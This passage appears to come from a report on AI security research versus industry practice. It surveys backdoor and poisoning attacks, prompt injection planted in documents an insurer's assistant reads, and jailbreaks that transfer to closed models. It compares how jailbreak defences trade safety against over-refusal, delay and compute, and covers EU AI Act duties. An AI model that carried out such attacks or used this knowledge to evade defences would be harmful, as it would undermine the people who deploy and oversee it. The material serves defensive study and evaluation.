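A few cases can't show how many companies are exposed to an attack. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI, just over half of whom had models in production. They asked whether outsiders had the access required for each of the six attacks that researchers study most.

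| Attack | What the attacker does | Access the attacker needs | Respondents whose systems gave outsiders this access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Alters training data to make the model less accurate | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Alters training data so that a hidden trigger controls the model's answer | Training data, and the ability to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model misclassifies it | Ability to submit inputs, with or without the model's weights | 4.1% with weights; 34.6% without |
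| Model stealing | Copies the model's behaviour | Ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | Ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Works out sensitive properties of the training data | The model's weights | 4.8% |

About a quarter of the respondents skipped at least one of the main questions about access, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. Every attack was possible against some of the systems, which supports the researchers. But only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both the weights and a way to submit inputs, the access that makes a gradient easiest to compute.

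Papers also tend to assume a moderate number of queries, while companies usually allow either few or none, or an unlimited number. Of 11 papers on evasion attacks that don't use the model's weights, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set their limit in that range, while 36.5% allowed no queries, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and 15.6% had no limit.

This mismatch is smaller than it looks. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million, and adding up the higher categories gives 24.1% of respondents who allowed at least 1,000. Grosse and colleagues make a similar adjustment when they discuss model stealing.

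The evidence on poisoning is also mixed. Researchers altered between 10% and 30% of the training data in 13 of the 16 papers considered, and more than 30% in the other three. Few outsiders could do this directly, since 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders had no access to their training data. However, many companies collect data from public sources, where an attacker could plant malicious data. Up to 30% of respondents got more than 30% of their data this way, though a single attacker is unlikely to control all of it.

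Researchers may also have paid too little attention to backdoors in pre-trained models. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) took a model that someone else had trained and adapted it with their own data. An attacker could hide a backdoor in such a model before the company downloads it, but only 12 of 32 papers on backdoors examined this kind of adaptation.

In a talk on the survey, Grosse (2024) listed the reasons practitioners in an earlier study gave for considering evasion irrelevant. Some controlled access to their data, some thought evasion didn't matter for their product, and some doubted anyone would attack. Yet in a survey Anderson cites, almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Grosse and colleagues found no correlation between respondents' knowledge of AI security and the access they gave outsiders. Companies probably set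 access mainly for business reasons, so a restriction that happens to block an attack could disappear when the product changes.

Grosse and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about six percentage points, but that figure doesn't account for their recruiting people through personal contacts, social media and professional groups. Most respondents' companies were headquartered in Europe or North America. Respondents could also report only the kinds of access they knew about.

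This survey and the three industry cases predate today's language-model agents. The cases date from 2021 and 2022, and Grosse and colleagues recruited participants between April and July 2023. They excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the insurer's team, which rents its model, might not have qualified. The insurer has little training data for a fraudster to poison, but anyone who files a claim can submit text that its assistant will read. The survey's percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to agents. The finding that attackers guess may well apply to agents, since an attacker can plant an instruction in a repair estimate by writing it in plain English.

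### What conferences publish

Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. In 89% of the papers, researchers considered only neural networks, although many companies use simpler models on tables of customer data. Researchers tested on images in 63% of the papers, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions. Only a fifth included experiments on real systems.

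More than a quarter of the papers didn't mention costs. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues report that only three gave a figure in money and none counted human effort. A company may also struggle to tell what an attacker is assumed to know. For example, one paper used "white box" for an attacker who knows the model but not its training data, and another called much the same attacker "gray box".

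Some researchers do study more than the model. In one paper, a team made real autonomous cars stop by showing them a flat "phantom" of a person. The cars responded as intended, because their developers had given priority to human shapes. An experiment that measured only misclassifications would have recorded this attack as a failure.

The 88 papers included 64 on attacks and 24 on defences, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. In Zhang's count of the works cited by review papers, the ratio was 1.24 to 1. It was 2.10 to 1 for papers from security venues and 1.12 to 1 for those from AI venues. Among the AI venues, the large machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML had somewhat more defence papers than attack papers, while the computer vision conference ECCV had 17 attack papers for each defence paper.

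These ratios depend on which reviews Zhang chose. A review of attacks by people without access to the model cited 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on defences with mathematical guarantees, cited 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The counts for all 16 reviews add up to 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 to 1, with papers cited by several reviews counted more than once. The ratio falls to 1.10 without the attack review and rises to 1.92 without the defence review.

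The exact figure of 1.24 therefore means little. Reviews also leave out recent work because they take time to write, and their authors may cite attacks and defences for different reasons. The evidence for an imbalance at the leading security conferences is stronger, because Zhang's citations and the direct count of 88 papers both point to it. In Zhang's data, the four conferences' ratios ranged from 1.95 to 3.50.

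Zhang attributes the imbalance to incentives. Each new model gives researchers something new to attack, and reviewers can see that an attack works. A defence is easier to discredit later, as happened with Sabre. Some attacks also require far fewer resources than the corresponding defences. Researchers can copy a neural network by measuring physical signals from the chip that runs it, using fairly accessible equipment, but preventing this may require redesigning the hardware.

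These explanations are plausible, but the counts aren't enough to test them. Conferences might reject more defence papers, researchers might submit fewer, or literature reviews might cite fewer of those published. Records of submissions and decisions would help distinguish these possibilities.

An imbalance might also be sensible, since researchers have to find weaknesses before they can fix them. Zhang replies that the gap grew between 2017 and 2022, when the field was maturing and should have moved on to solutions. But developers kept releasing new kinds of model with new weaknesses, which makes this reply less convincing.

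Counts of attacks and defences also don't show how often researchers study systems in use. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' had titles or abstracts containing terms related to sensitive uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

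Those figures are shares of all the generative AI papers, and they measure topics better than they measure research on deployed systems. A paper that mentions hospitals may describe a laboratory test, and a study of live customer-service logs might contain none of the search terms. Strauss and colleagues also used two language models to sort the papers about testing and evaluation. The models labeled only about 15% to 35% of these as dealing substantially with systems after deployment, but left many unclassified.

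The collection contained only four papers on moderation and filtering, the kind of protection the insurer is considering. It may have missed some, since Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website. They argue that companies have the data needed to study deployed systems but also have commercial reasons not to publish their findings, while universities would publish but can't get the data. If so, lack of access partly explains why academics seem uninterested in real systems.

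### The case for and against preparing for rare attacks

In a 2022 online discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave a practical reason to ignore adversarial examples. Plenty of more common attacks already got past detectors, so "why prioritize this one?" He added that the expensive part for a criminal was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without a recognisable pattern, not calculating the altered input.

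Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn this into a calculation. A robust model, which resists altered inputs, usually makes more mistakes on ordinary ones. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the company loses by making the model robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong no more often than other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only when

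z < pA.

If the model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the company can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for robustness, before counting the extra cost of training. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models and should rely more on other controls. Cryptographic signatures, for example, can show whether anyone has tampered with training data.

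The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, their equation gives

z < kpA / (1 − p + kp).

Of the insurer's 20,000 documents, 20 are malicious, so p is 0.1%. With a model that is 95% accurate and equal costs, the insurer could accept a loss of less than 0.1 percentage points. If a fraudulent payment costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, it could accept a loss of 8.6 points. The insurer can estimate k from its own accounts, but it can estimate p only from the attacks it has noticed.

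The strongest objection to giving rare attacks a low priority is that a company with no record of gradient attacks may have missed several that worked. Membership inference is especially hard to notice, because the attacker can send ordinary-looking queries and leave the system working normally. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that their evidence has this limit. In a poster, Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods that could reveal how someone made an altered input.

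Later papers can make the evidence seem newer than it is. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the observation that no real intruder is known to have used a gradient attack. It also gives reasons specific to its field, such as that outsiders can't query these detectors. But the cited observation dates from 2022, and repeating it doesn't confirm that it still holds.

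Another argument for studying rare attacks is that defences take a long time to develop, so researchers who wait for criminals to use an attack will start too late. Attacks can also quickly become easier to carry out. Once researchers have published working code, a criminal can use it without understanding gradients. Berlin made his point about engineering costs before AI tools could do much of that engineering. A criminal may not need the target's weights either, since some jailbreaks developed on small open models also work on closed ones.

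On its own, though, this argument would justify almost any attack paper, because any attack might become common one day. It is most convincing when an attacker would gain a lot and a defence would take years to deploy, as with the cameras in millions of cars, and much less convincing when an attack needs the model's weights and produces only a blurred logo.

Companies and researchers also make different decisions. The insurer has to spend this year's budget on the likeliest losses, so requiring a human signature on payments should come before paying for a robust model. Researchers can investigate attacks that few companies face today. In a talk, Carlini (2021) urged researchers to attack and defend real systems, but said he cared less about whether a defence was robust than about whether people learned something new from it. By that standard, a failed defence can still be good research, although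 the insurer couldn't use it.

### Changing the incentives

Zhang wants stronger incentives for defence research but leaves their design to others. Conferences could give defence papers more credit, recruit reviewers from industry, or ask researchers to base their threat models on real incidents. None of the studies above tested whether these changes would work, but their findings suggest some likely problems.

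More defence papers wouldn't necessarily mean more protection. Researchers have published many GAN-based defences, but Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues found no record of one in sustained use. Zhang accepts that in some areas the real shortage may be of engineering and maintenance, and cites research showing that a defence against one threat can make another worse. Rewarding independent tests of existing defences, including tests the defences fail, would probably help more. Carlini's work on Sabre was more useful to a potential buyer than another untested defence would have been.

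Reviewers from industry could say whether an attack would reach the model, or whether a criminal would bother with it. The Facebook case shows that much of this is hidden from outsiders. But these reviewers might judge research by their employers' current priorities. Apruzzese and colleagues report that in a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most participants didn't know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning. Some reviewers would also have a commercial interest in papers about their employer's products. Conferences could limit both problems by asking industry reviewers to comment on the threat model and leaving the decision to others.

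Threat models based on incidents would be more realistic, but there was little public material to build them from, and the search of the AI Incident Database returned only eight results. Public reports also leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Companies' own queues of suspicious cases are a better source, and Apruzzese and colleagues released their 100 phishing pages for others to use. Strauss and colleagues propose giving verified academics limited samples of companies' logs and accredited auditors deeper access, with legal protection for participants. Companies could also publish outlines of their systems, like the description of Facebook's four layers, to help academics build more realistic test systems without access to customer data.

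Researchers can make some improvements on their own, such as stating exactly what access an attack requires, how many queries it uses, and how much skilled work went into it. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating the work from the history of changes to the attack's code, which is imperfect but takes little effort. The insurer could then compare the cost of the attack with what a fraudster would gain from a false claim.

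## Laboratory tests of defences under production constraints

Researchers usually test a defence on a fixed set of attacks and report how far the attack success rate falls, but published defences have often failed against adaptive attacks. A company like the insurer would also want to know how many honest claims the defence delays, how long each check takes, how much computing it uses, and whether the assistant still reads estimates accurately with the defence switched on. The defence might also interfere with the insurer's existing controls.

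In their review paper *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise the habit of judging jailbreak research by attack success rate alone. They note that many defences screen each request by running the model several times or calling a second model. A company pays for those extra runs on every harmless request too.

### False alarms on a large service

Imagine a chat service that receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day, then,

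attacks caught = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

false alarms = 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990

share of alarms that are correct = 950 / (950 + 99,990) ≈ 0.94%.

More than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. As with the insurer's detector, the false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. The table shows the effect of lowering the false positive rate for a detector that still catches 95% of attacks.

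| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct | Staff time on false alarms, at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 0.9% | 5,000 hours |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 8.7% | 500 hours |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 49% | 50 hours |
| 0.001% | 100 | 90% | 5 hours |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the service would need about 625 people working eight-hour days just to dismiss false alarms, compared with six or seven at 0.01%.

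The table slightly overstates the detector's performance, because raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would also let more attacks through. If detection fell to 70% at a false positive rate of 0.01%, about 41% of alarms would still be correct, but the service would miss 300 attacks a day instead of 50. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed attack does.

How many false alarms a service can tolerate depends partly on what it does after an alarm. Refusing the request loses a customer's work, and sending it to a person takes staff time. The service could instead ask the user to confirm an action, or let the model answer without access to tools. Many customers wouldn't notice the missing tools, so the service could tolerate more false alarms if it chose that option.

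Most academic test sets are too small to measure rates this low. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless inputs, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). XSTest, a popular benchmark, has 250 harmless prompts, so a detector that raises no false alarms on it could still have a rate of 1.2%, or 120,000 false alarms a day on this service. Researchers would need to test about 30,000 harmless inputs without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.01%.

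### The side effects of eleven defences

In July 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured several of these drawbacks together in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. They applied eleven published jailbreak defences to six small open models and gave the models harmful questions, harmless questions, mathematics problems, health and law exam questions, and instructions that a program could check. They used GPT-4o mini to decide whether each reply was a refusal and checked 200 of its labels by hand.

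The table shows some of the results for Mistral 7B, one of the models. The ordinary messages come from Open Assistant, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| Defence | How it works | Harmful questions accepted | Ordinary messages refused | Mathematics problems solved | Response time, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.0% | 2.0% | 55% | 1.0 |
| PPL | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 27.5% | 43.3% | 55% | 1.1 |
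| LlamaGuard | A separate safety model checks the answer | 25.5% | 2.0% | 55% | 1.0 |
| Self-Exam | The model checks its own answer | 25.6% | 3.5% | 55% | 1.1 |
| SmoothLLM | Runs several altered copies of the prompt | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% | 6.1 |
| Self-Defend | The model considers whether the request is safe before answering | 1.0% | 67.7% | 1% | 1.1 |

Self-Defend affected two models so differently that a company could not have predicted the results on one from the results on the other. On one model, it almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also refused two-thirds of ordinary messages and made the model useless at mathematics. On Llama 3.1 8B, it refused only 4.4% of ordinary messages and left the mathematics score unchanged at 81%, but accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 14%.

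Zhang and colleagues recommend PPL as the safest default for general-purpose assistants because it takes little compute and barely affects exam scores. But on all six models, it refused between 43% and 45% of ordinary messages and reduced the share of harmful questions accepted by at most 3.5 percentage points. Few businesses would want that as a default. Exam questions may have passed the filter more often than ordinary messages because they are well-formed text.

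The safety results also understate what some defences can do. The harmful questions were plain requests with no jailbreak, so SmoothLLM, which is designed to disrupt adversarial prompts, had little to disrupt. The study therefore measured most of SmoothLLM's drawbacks but very little of its intended benefit.

The measured side effects also call for caution. PPL's average reply was slightly longer than the undefended model's, which is odd for a filter that refuses so much, unless the average leaves out refused messages. LlamaGuard added no measurable delay on Mistral, but it raised the average number of input tokens from 41 to 622, which would increase the bill for a customer who pays by the token. It also cut Llama's accuracy on health questions from 53% to 15%, though the score doesn't separate wrong answers from those the safety model blocked.

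All six models are small, and every test was in English. Zhang and colleagues also warn that delay and energy use depend on the hardware and software that run the model, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute figures.

### Zero successful attacks and 117 refusals

In September 2026, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that a perfect security score can be misleading. They built an agent with tools, memory and document retrieval, then added each of 16 defences in turn. They used XSTest, which contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that are designed to sound suspicious. One defence in the July study refused to answer the harmless prompt "Why should black beans never be president?" because it classified the question as racial discrimination.

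Erase-and-Check is a defence that repeatedly deletes parts of a prompt and checks whether what remains is harmful. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the attack success rate from 2.5% to 0%. But it also fully or partly refused 117 of the harmless prompts (46.8%), compared with 20 (8.0%) for the undefended model.

The defence's effect on harmful answers is much less certain than its effect on refusals, since chance can't plausibly explain 97 extra refusals. An attack success rate of 2.5% on 200 prompts means about five harmful answers, and if the defence made no difference, chance would produce a gap of five to zero about 6% of the time.

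On Llama 3.1 8B, Erase-and-Check refused 46.8% of harmless prompts designed to sound dangerous. Few of a company's customers write such prompts, so it would probably refuse a smaller share of theirs. On Qwen3.5-4B, an even smaller model, the same defence refused only 2.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% without it. Llama 3.1 8B is at best a surrogate for a large commercial model, which might judge the shortened prompts better, or might already refuse the harmful ones and gain nothing from the defence. A commercial model would also come with its developer's own filters, which the experiment didn't include.

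Two other defences, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, had attack success rates of 0% on both models but also refused every harmless prompt, so they did no better than a program that refuses everything. Liu measured far lower false positive rates for Meta's detectors, which are also named Prompt Guard, so the way the researchers set up Prompt Guard could explain its extreme result.

Mia and colleagues combined security, usefulness and efficiency into one overall score, and the undefended agent ranked in the top three on both models. This is a useful warning that a defence can make a system worse overall. But the score weights the three parts equally, and the insurer might care much more about a fraudulent payment than about a two-second delay. The insurer would do better to apply its own weights to the separate results.

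### Defences that cost little

Some defences did well without much overhead. Mia and colleagues also tested nine published jailbreak methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 harmful requests per method. The table gives the average success rate of those attacks. The refusals and response times come from the XSTest experiment.

| Defence | Jailbreak success rate | Harmless prompts refused | Response time |
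|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.6 seconds |
| Erase-and-Check | 21.1% | 46.8% | 19.2 seconds |
| SmoothLLM | 20.0% | 10.0% | 59.3 seconds |
| Paraphrase | 0.7% | 33.2% | 41.5 seconds |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% | 14.7 seconds |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% | 15.5 seconds |

Erase-and-Check scored perfectly on plain harmful prompts, but about a fifth of jailbreaks still worked against it. SafeProbing, which looks for signs during generation that the model recognises a request as unsafe, did much better. It cut the jailbreak success rate by 85%, added less than two seconds of delay, and refused no more harmless prompts than the undefended model. The model's usefulness score, which combined relevance, quality and helpfulness, fell only from 76.0% to 74.6%.

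So strong protection doesn't have to be slow or annoying, at least against fixed attacks on this model. But on Qwen3.5-4B, SafeProbing roughly doubled the response time and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 2.4% to 7.6%. SafeProbing also needs access to the model while it generates an answer. The insurer doesn't have that access because it rents a closed model, but the model's developer could install SafeProbing.

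The insurer could use Self-Reminder, which only adds safety instructions to the prompt. On Llama, it nearly tripled refusals of harmless prompts. On Qwen, it cut the success rate of plain harmful prompts from 3.7% to 1.0% and made responses slightly faster, while the model refused 4.8% of harmless prompts. The insurer could test Self-Reminder on its own model in an afternoon to see which result to expect.

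Retraining a model to resist attacks also avoids delay, because it happens before anyone uses the model. Xu and colleagues point out that this adds very little cost per request, but that developers have to repeat the training for each model and need its weights. Some successful defences are invisible to customers, perhaps partly because a developer can build them into the next version of a model. The insurer then sees only a model that is harder to trick.

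Delay matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent may call its model many times to finish one task. A two-second check on each of 15 calls adds half a minute. Laboratory timings exaggerate some of the delay, since companies usually have faster hardware, but even a very efficient company would struggle to offset an 11-fold slowdown. The slowdown from SmoothLLM ranged from about 4-fold on Llama to 11-fold on Qwen in the September comparison, and was 6-fold on Mistral in the July study.

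### Combining defences

Most companies have more than one control, so they need to know how a new one will affect the rest. With two detectors, some of these effects can be calculated. Suppose the chat service adds a second detector as good as the first and their errors are independent. If the service blocks a request when either detector raises an alarm, its false positive rate nearly doubles, to 1.99%. If it blocks only when both do, the rate falls to 0.01% and it still catches 90% of attacks, so about 47% of blocked requests are attacks.

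The second arrangement can also take little compute, because the service could run a fast detector on every request and a slow one only on the 1% that the fast one flags. Its weakness is that it assumes the two detectors make independent mistakes. If both developers trained on the same public examples, their detectors will probably make many of the same mistakes, and the second will remove fewer false alarms.

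Other defences interact, so their combined effect can't be calculated from their separate effects. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests defences separately and together. The team started with 35 papers on protecting machine-learning models from threats such as altered inputs, poisoned data and theft. Eleven had no public artifact. The team dropped another four because their code worked on tables of data and the system handles images, and six because of bugs the team couldn't fix. The remaining 14 produced results within 3% of the published ones, in some cases after the team updated old software packages.

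Sharma and colleagues compare their success rate of about 40% with the 20% from the 2023 audit by Olszewski and colleagues. The 40% is a share of all papers, and the audit's figure calculated the same way was only 8%. The gap is therefore larger than the comparison suggests, but Sharma's team chose its 35 papers by hand and repaired code that the earlier auditors might have given up on.

A defence that runs on its own may still not work with other components. One program designed to find suspicious training images only output a list of zeros and ones, so Landseer had to delete the marked images before the next defence could use the result. Other defences worked only with their developers' own choice of preprocessing or training method. These problems are minor when an engineer is installing one defence, but they become a large obstacle when comparing twenty.

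The team put 11 defences into Landseer and tested more than 700 combinations. In a comparison with earlier research, 8 of 15 pairings of defence types worsened at least one measure. For example, adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand altered inputs, conflicted with watermarks that owners hide in a model to prove theft. In earlier experiments, it had mostly suppressed the watermark.

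Some conflicts depended on when a defence was applied. Adversarial training conflicted with a method that cleans a model of poisoned data after training, but removing suspicious images before training improved the results of both defences. When certain other defences were present, removing suspicious images before adding the watermark worked better than the reverse order.

These findings are useful for anyone planning to combine defences, but the smaller effects may be noise. Sharma and colleagues treat a change of more than 2% in a measure as interference, yet accept differences of up to 3% as normal variation when repeating a published experiment. Changes above 5%, which they call severe, are more convincing. They also used only one small image-recognition network and one standard set of tiny photographs. Different versions of the same type of defence may not behave alike, which could explain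 why three of the 15 pairings contradicted earlier studies.

The list of conflicts should not be applied to language models, but defences could easily interfere with each other there too. If the insurer rewrote every document to disrupt hidden instructions before running its detector, the rewriting might remove the odd wording that the detector looks for. Running the detector first would avoid this. Testing either defence alone would not reveal the problem.

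### How realistic are tests of agents?

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies that attacked AI agents and 11 benchmarks for such attacks. Only seven of the studies tested a defence. Sixteen of the studies and ten of the benchmarks used a single agent, so there was less evidence about systems in which agents pass work to one another. Few of the studies followed an attack from one session to the next or examined whether human approval worked.

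These counts don't cover the whole field, because Baek and colleagues included only studies with at least one public artifact, and most of the benchmarks come from those studies. The focus on single agents doesn't matter for a company that uses only one, like the insurer. The lack of tests on human approval is more serious, because many companies rely on human approval, and an employee who sees hundreds of harmless payment requests may stop reading them carefully.

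Some of the test settings are fairly realistic. MCPTox uses 353 real tools from 45 live servers, and another benchmark covers 44 deployment scenarios with 22 leading models. But a test with realistic tools can still have unrealistic traffic. AgentDojo has 97 harmless tasks, so a defence that disrupted none of them could still disrupt about 3% of the insurer's tasks in production, even if those tasks were exactly like AgentDojo's.

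Researchers also define a successful attack differently. Baek and colleagues distinguish between changing the model's answer, changing what the agent decides to do, and causing a confirmed change outside the agent. In the insurer's case, the assistant might write that a false claim is valid, then try to draft a payment, then place the draft in the payment system. A study that counts a changed answer as success will report a higher rate than one that counts only confirmed changes outside the agent, and a defence might stop one of these outcomes without stopping the others.

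In the September comparison, for example, Mia and colleagues tested an attack on an agent's planning, which led to a harmful final answer in 11.5% of cases. A defence called Self-Eval reduced this to 0%. But the share of unsafe plans was 91% without the defence and 94% with it, and the average time per task rose from about two minutes to more than eight. Judging the defence only by final answers would overstate its protection, because an agent that can draft payments may have done the damage before it writes its final answer.

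### Better tests

The easiest improvement is to report false alarms and overhead alongside attack success. According to Zhang and colleagues, papers that introduce defences typically measure only some of the defences' side effects. A paper could give the detection rate at several low false positive rates, the number of harmless inputs used for each figure, and the extra time and tokens per request. Researchers already have most of this information when they finish an experiment. Baek and colleagues would add the number of model calls and the amount of human intervention, which matter more for agents.

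Such reporting would let companies rule out many defences quickly. It wouldn't settle which of the others to buy, because overhead varies so much by model. It could also make some defences look efficient because they do less. A filter that rejects a request saves the time and tokens needed to answer it, as Mia and colleagues point out, so researchers should report both separately for the requests that the system completes.

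Tests on realistic traffic would address a more basic problem, but universities can't run them alone. The July study used two sets of harmless messages, which gave very different results, and neither can stand in for claim letters. PPL refused about 43% to 45% of the ordinary messages in Open Assistant but only 12% to 20% of those in XSTest, which are designed to sound suspicious. Most other defences refused XSTest messages more often.

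A company can better estimate a detector's false positive rate by running it on live traffic without letting it block anything. On the chat service, a day's trial would produce about 100,000 alarms, and staff could read a random 500 of them to estimate how many are false. Researchers would still have to write attacks to measure how many the detector misses, because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would probably contain none. The company could publish the false positive rate without releasing any customer's text, although it might not want to reveal a weakness in its defences.

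Shared testbeds make comparisons fairer because every defence faces the same models, attacks and harmless inputs. They also save work, because once someone has packaged a defence for Landseer, others can try it in new combinations without repairing the code again. However, developers may tune their defences to the testbed. Keeping some test inputs secret and replacing them regularly would help, but somebody has to pay for that after the original project ends.

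A testbed with fixed attacks also fails to show how a defence holds up against attackers who adapt to it. Baek and colleagues ask researchers to state what the attacker knows, how many attempts they get, and whether they adapt to the defence. Adaptive tests need skilled people and must be repeated for each defence, so it would make sense to save them for the few defences that pass the simpler tests. The insurer's trial could then begin with defences that refuse few honest claims and have already withstood adaptive attacks.

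## Research results compared with legal and audit requirements

Suppose the insurer's trial goes well and it installs a detector. An auditor then wants an identified risk, a control that reduces it, a test with an acceptance criterion (a pass mark chosen in advance), and a named person in charge. The auditor also asks what happens when the model behind the assistant changes, and expects someone to keep the records current. The university's paper provides only part of this, because it reports how often certain attacks worked on certain models in an experiment that ended before publication.

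Researchers could supply more of the information needed to meet legal and audit requirements than they usually do, but not all of it, because only the company knows its own losses, staff and systems.

### Two duties in the EU AI Act

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act are directly relevant to AI security research. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices, hiring, border control and critical infrastructure. It requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life (European Commission, *Article 15*). The provider, usually the organisation that developed the system, must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also resist outsiders who try to change how it behaves. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components,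 adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

Most items on that list are common topics at security conferences. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, few practitioners gave outsiders the access that poisoning requires, but a provider of a high-risk system will still have to consider the attack and explain why its measures are appropriate. The list also includes poisoned pre-trained components, which researchers seemed to have neglected, according to the same survey.

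Prompt injection isn't on Article 15's list of attacks, but it arguably falls under the article's general duty, since a claimant who hides an instruction in a repair estimate is an outsider trying to alter the system's output. The vocabulary can also mislead, because machine-learning researchers often call a model "robust" if it withstands altered inputs, while Article 15 treats such inputs as a cybersecurity matter and uses robustness mainly for errors, faults and inconsistencies. Nolte's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect the legal terms with the research.

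Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, *Article 55*, they must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The experts who led the drafting of the accompanying code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

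Jailbreak research fits Article 55 fairly well, because a jailbreak may release a dangerous capability that the developer tried to block. Research on planted instructions fits Article 15 better, since the damage depends on what a particular system can do. The insurer's assistant may fall under neither article. The Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the handling of repair claims. The assistant's auditor could still use Article 15's requirements as a reasonable checklist.

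The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* states that the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*.

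Neither article sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of tests. Technical standards are supposed to fill in some of this detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard the Commission requested to support a law, is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. But the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original 2025 deadline for the high-risk standards, and the delay was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the duties. Where no standard covers an attack, a provider has to decide for itself what "appropriate" means and be ready to defend that decision.

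### How the Code of Practice judges a test

Until a harmonised standard exists, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. A developer that follows neither the code nor a standard must show the European Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a full evaluation to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting. A developer might support this with large enough samples, repeated runs, and evidence that the test data was not used in training. External validity means the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. For this, the developer might document how the test environment differs from real use. Reproducibility means much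 the same as it does in audits of research code.

Many published experiments would have trouble meeting these criteria. For example, Evertz and colleagues found actual or likely data leakage in about two-thirds of the papers they reviewed. But a developer can support its claim of reproducibility by giving its code and data securely to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. University researchers might never see that material, so they could be unable to check a result that meets the Code's requirements.

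The Code requires developers to keep descriptions of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Academic artifacts often stop working much sooner. Mirkovic and colleagues could reuse fewer than half of those with the top badge. Documentation is easier to preserve than working software, so an auditor in 2035 might be able to read exactly how a developer tested a model but be unable to repeat the tests.

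When developers plan how to protect a model's weights, the Code also requires them to consider groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. These groups have substantial infrastructure but no existing access to the company. To compare a published attack with that threat, a developer would need to know how much skilled work and money the attack took. Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers rarely report this.

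### Outside evaluators

Developers that follow the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff, unless the model is no riskier than another that already counts as safe. They are also exempt if they search early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and can't find any. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

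Suitable qualifications for an evaluation team include a PhD or recognised publications relevant to the risk, or having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

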